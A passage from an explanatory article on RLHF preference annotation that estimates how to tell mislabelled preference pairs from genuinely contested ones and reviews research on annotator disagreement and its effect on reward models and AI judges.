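More fundamentally, the altered images near a category boundary still had one correct label, whereas a truly tied preference pair has none.

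### Asking three more annotators

Collecting more labels can show whether a pair is clear or close. Suppose the recorded label favours response B, and three new annotators all choose A. If each annotator were equally likely to choose either response, all three would choose A with probability 0.5³ = 0.125.

Now suppose annotators intend to choose A 95% of the time and 10% of labels are flipped. Each new label favours A with probability 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.86, and three new labels all favour A with probability 0.86³ = 0.64. Three contradictions are about five times as likely on this clear pair as on one where annotators are evenly split, where the probability is 0.5³ = 0.125.

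That ratio still has to be combined with how common each kind of pair is. If half of all pairs are clear and half are coin tosses, and three new annotators contradict a recorded label, the chance that the pair is clear and mislabelled is only 41%. The chance is this low because only 14% of clear pairs are mislabelled, so most of the other contradicted labels are on coin tosses. If a reward model has already selected pairs that are equally likely to be mislabelled clear pairs or coin tosses, the three contradictions raise the chance to 84%.

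A split vote among three new labels is much less informative than a unanimous one. A two-to-one vote for A is slightly more likely if the pair is hard and annotators choose as if by coin toss (probability 0.38) than if the pair is mislabelled (0.31). Collecting five new labels instead of three would raise the likelihood ratio for a unanimous vote for A from five to fifteen in favour of mislabelling.

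Even when the pair is certainly clear, the original label may record what the annotator really chose. In such pairs, 14% of labels oppose the better response, with 9.5 percentage points coming from flips and 4.5 from annotators who really chose B. A label that opposes the better response therefore has a 68% chance of being flipped, however many other people label the pair. The one-label limit still applies, even when the three-label condition for estimating annotators' error rates is met.

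Evidence about how the annotator made the choice could help tell mislabelled pairs from hard ones. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to record how people read the prompt and responses. It suggests treating unusually fast reading as a sign of a poor-quality label, and repeated rereading as a sign of low confidence. Fast reading is a plausible sign of a slip, and rereading a plausible sign of a hard pair, but the idea needs testing against labels known to be flipped.

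Some researchers require more annotators per item. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) keeps only items with at least four, because one dissenter among three could be a wrong click. It cites an estimate that two random mistakes might be 100 times less likely than one. With three annotators, that ratio would require a flip rate of about 1%. At a flip rate of 10%, two flips are only nine times less likely than one.

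### When people firmly disagree

Three new labels can also all contradict the original when people have stable, opposing preferences about the pair. If 20% of people firmly prefer B and 10% of labels are flipped, each new label is A with probability 0.74, and all three are A with probability 0.41. Treating a unanimous panel as proof of a mistake would therefore often overrule the minority who prefer B.

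Asking the original annotator again is more informative here. Someone who firmly prefers B will record B again 90% of the time, while someone who prefers A and slipped will do so only 10% of the time, if slips are independent. A second B therefore favours a real preference for B by nine to one. This calculation also assumes that the preference hasn't changed, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* questions because an annotator's state can affect the answer. If it does, more labels may not converge on one stable preference.

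Most datasets don't allow even the simpler comparison between people, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) found few that allow comparison between groups of annotators. In PRISM, no two people judge the same item, and the published HelpSteer2 labels don't identify annotators. MultiPref has two labels from crowdworkers and two from experts on each of 10,461 pairs. *Whose Gold?* found large disagreement between groups on individual items, which a ranking of a few models can hide.

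*Diverging Preferences* counted the pairs on which annotators chose opposite responses, leaving out those with only ties or slight preferences. The counted pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2, for which the researchers had obtained the individual labels. They then read 50 of these pairs from each dataset to identify the causes of the disagreement, allowing several per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
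|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, the user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response is 356 words long and the other is 53, and people would understandably disagree about which is better.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites this work as showing that annotation error accounts for fewer than 25% of disagreements. But the "errors" category covers false or broken responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, and doesn't include wrong clicks. Each annotator also judged a pair only once, so we can't tell from the data which disagreements would remain if they judged it again.

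Researchers also distinguish error from disagreement in different ways. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats lapses of attention and unclear instructions as noise, and differences in beliefs or experience as signal. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses "disagreement" only for cases where people prefer the same response by different amounts, and treats certain logical conflicts between labels as annotation errors. If that rule covered every reversed preference, the disagreement over the necklace answers would count as an error.

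Treating such disagreement as noise makes reward models favour one response too strongly. In *Diverging Preferences*, a model trained on HelpSteer2's aggregated ratings predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between the two responses when annotators agreed on a winner. The gap was still 1.34 when annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, compared with 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. Training a language model on those rewards pushes it toward one group's preferences almost as strongly as if everyone agreed.

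The same problem affects evaluation. The paper found that AI judges consistently pick a winner on contested pairs, and can penalise a model for refusing a borderline request or asking what an ambiguous prompt means, even though a developer may have chosen that behaviour because users disagree.

If the individual labels are kept, reward models can be trained to predict a range of rewards for each response instead of a single number. Doing so improved the AUROC for telling contested pairs from agreed ones by 0.16 over standard reward models. The method identifies pairs on which people are likely to disagree, but not which of their labels are mistakes.
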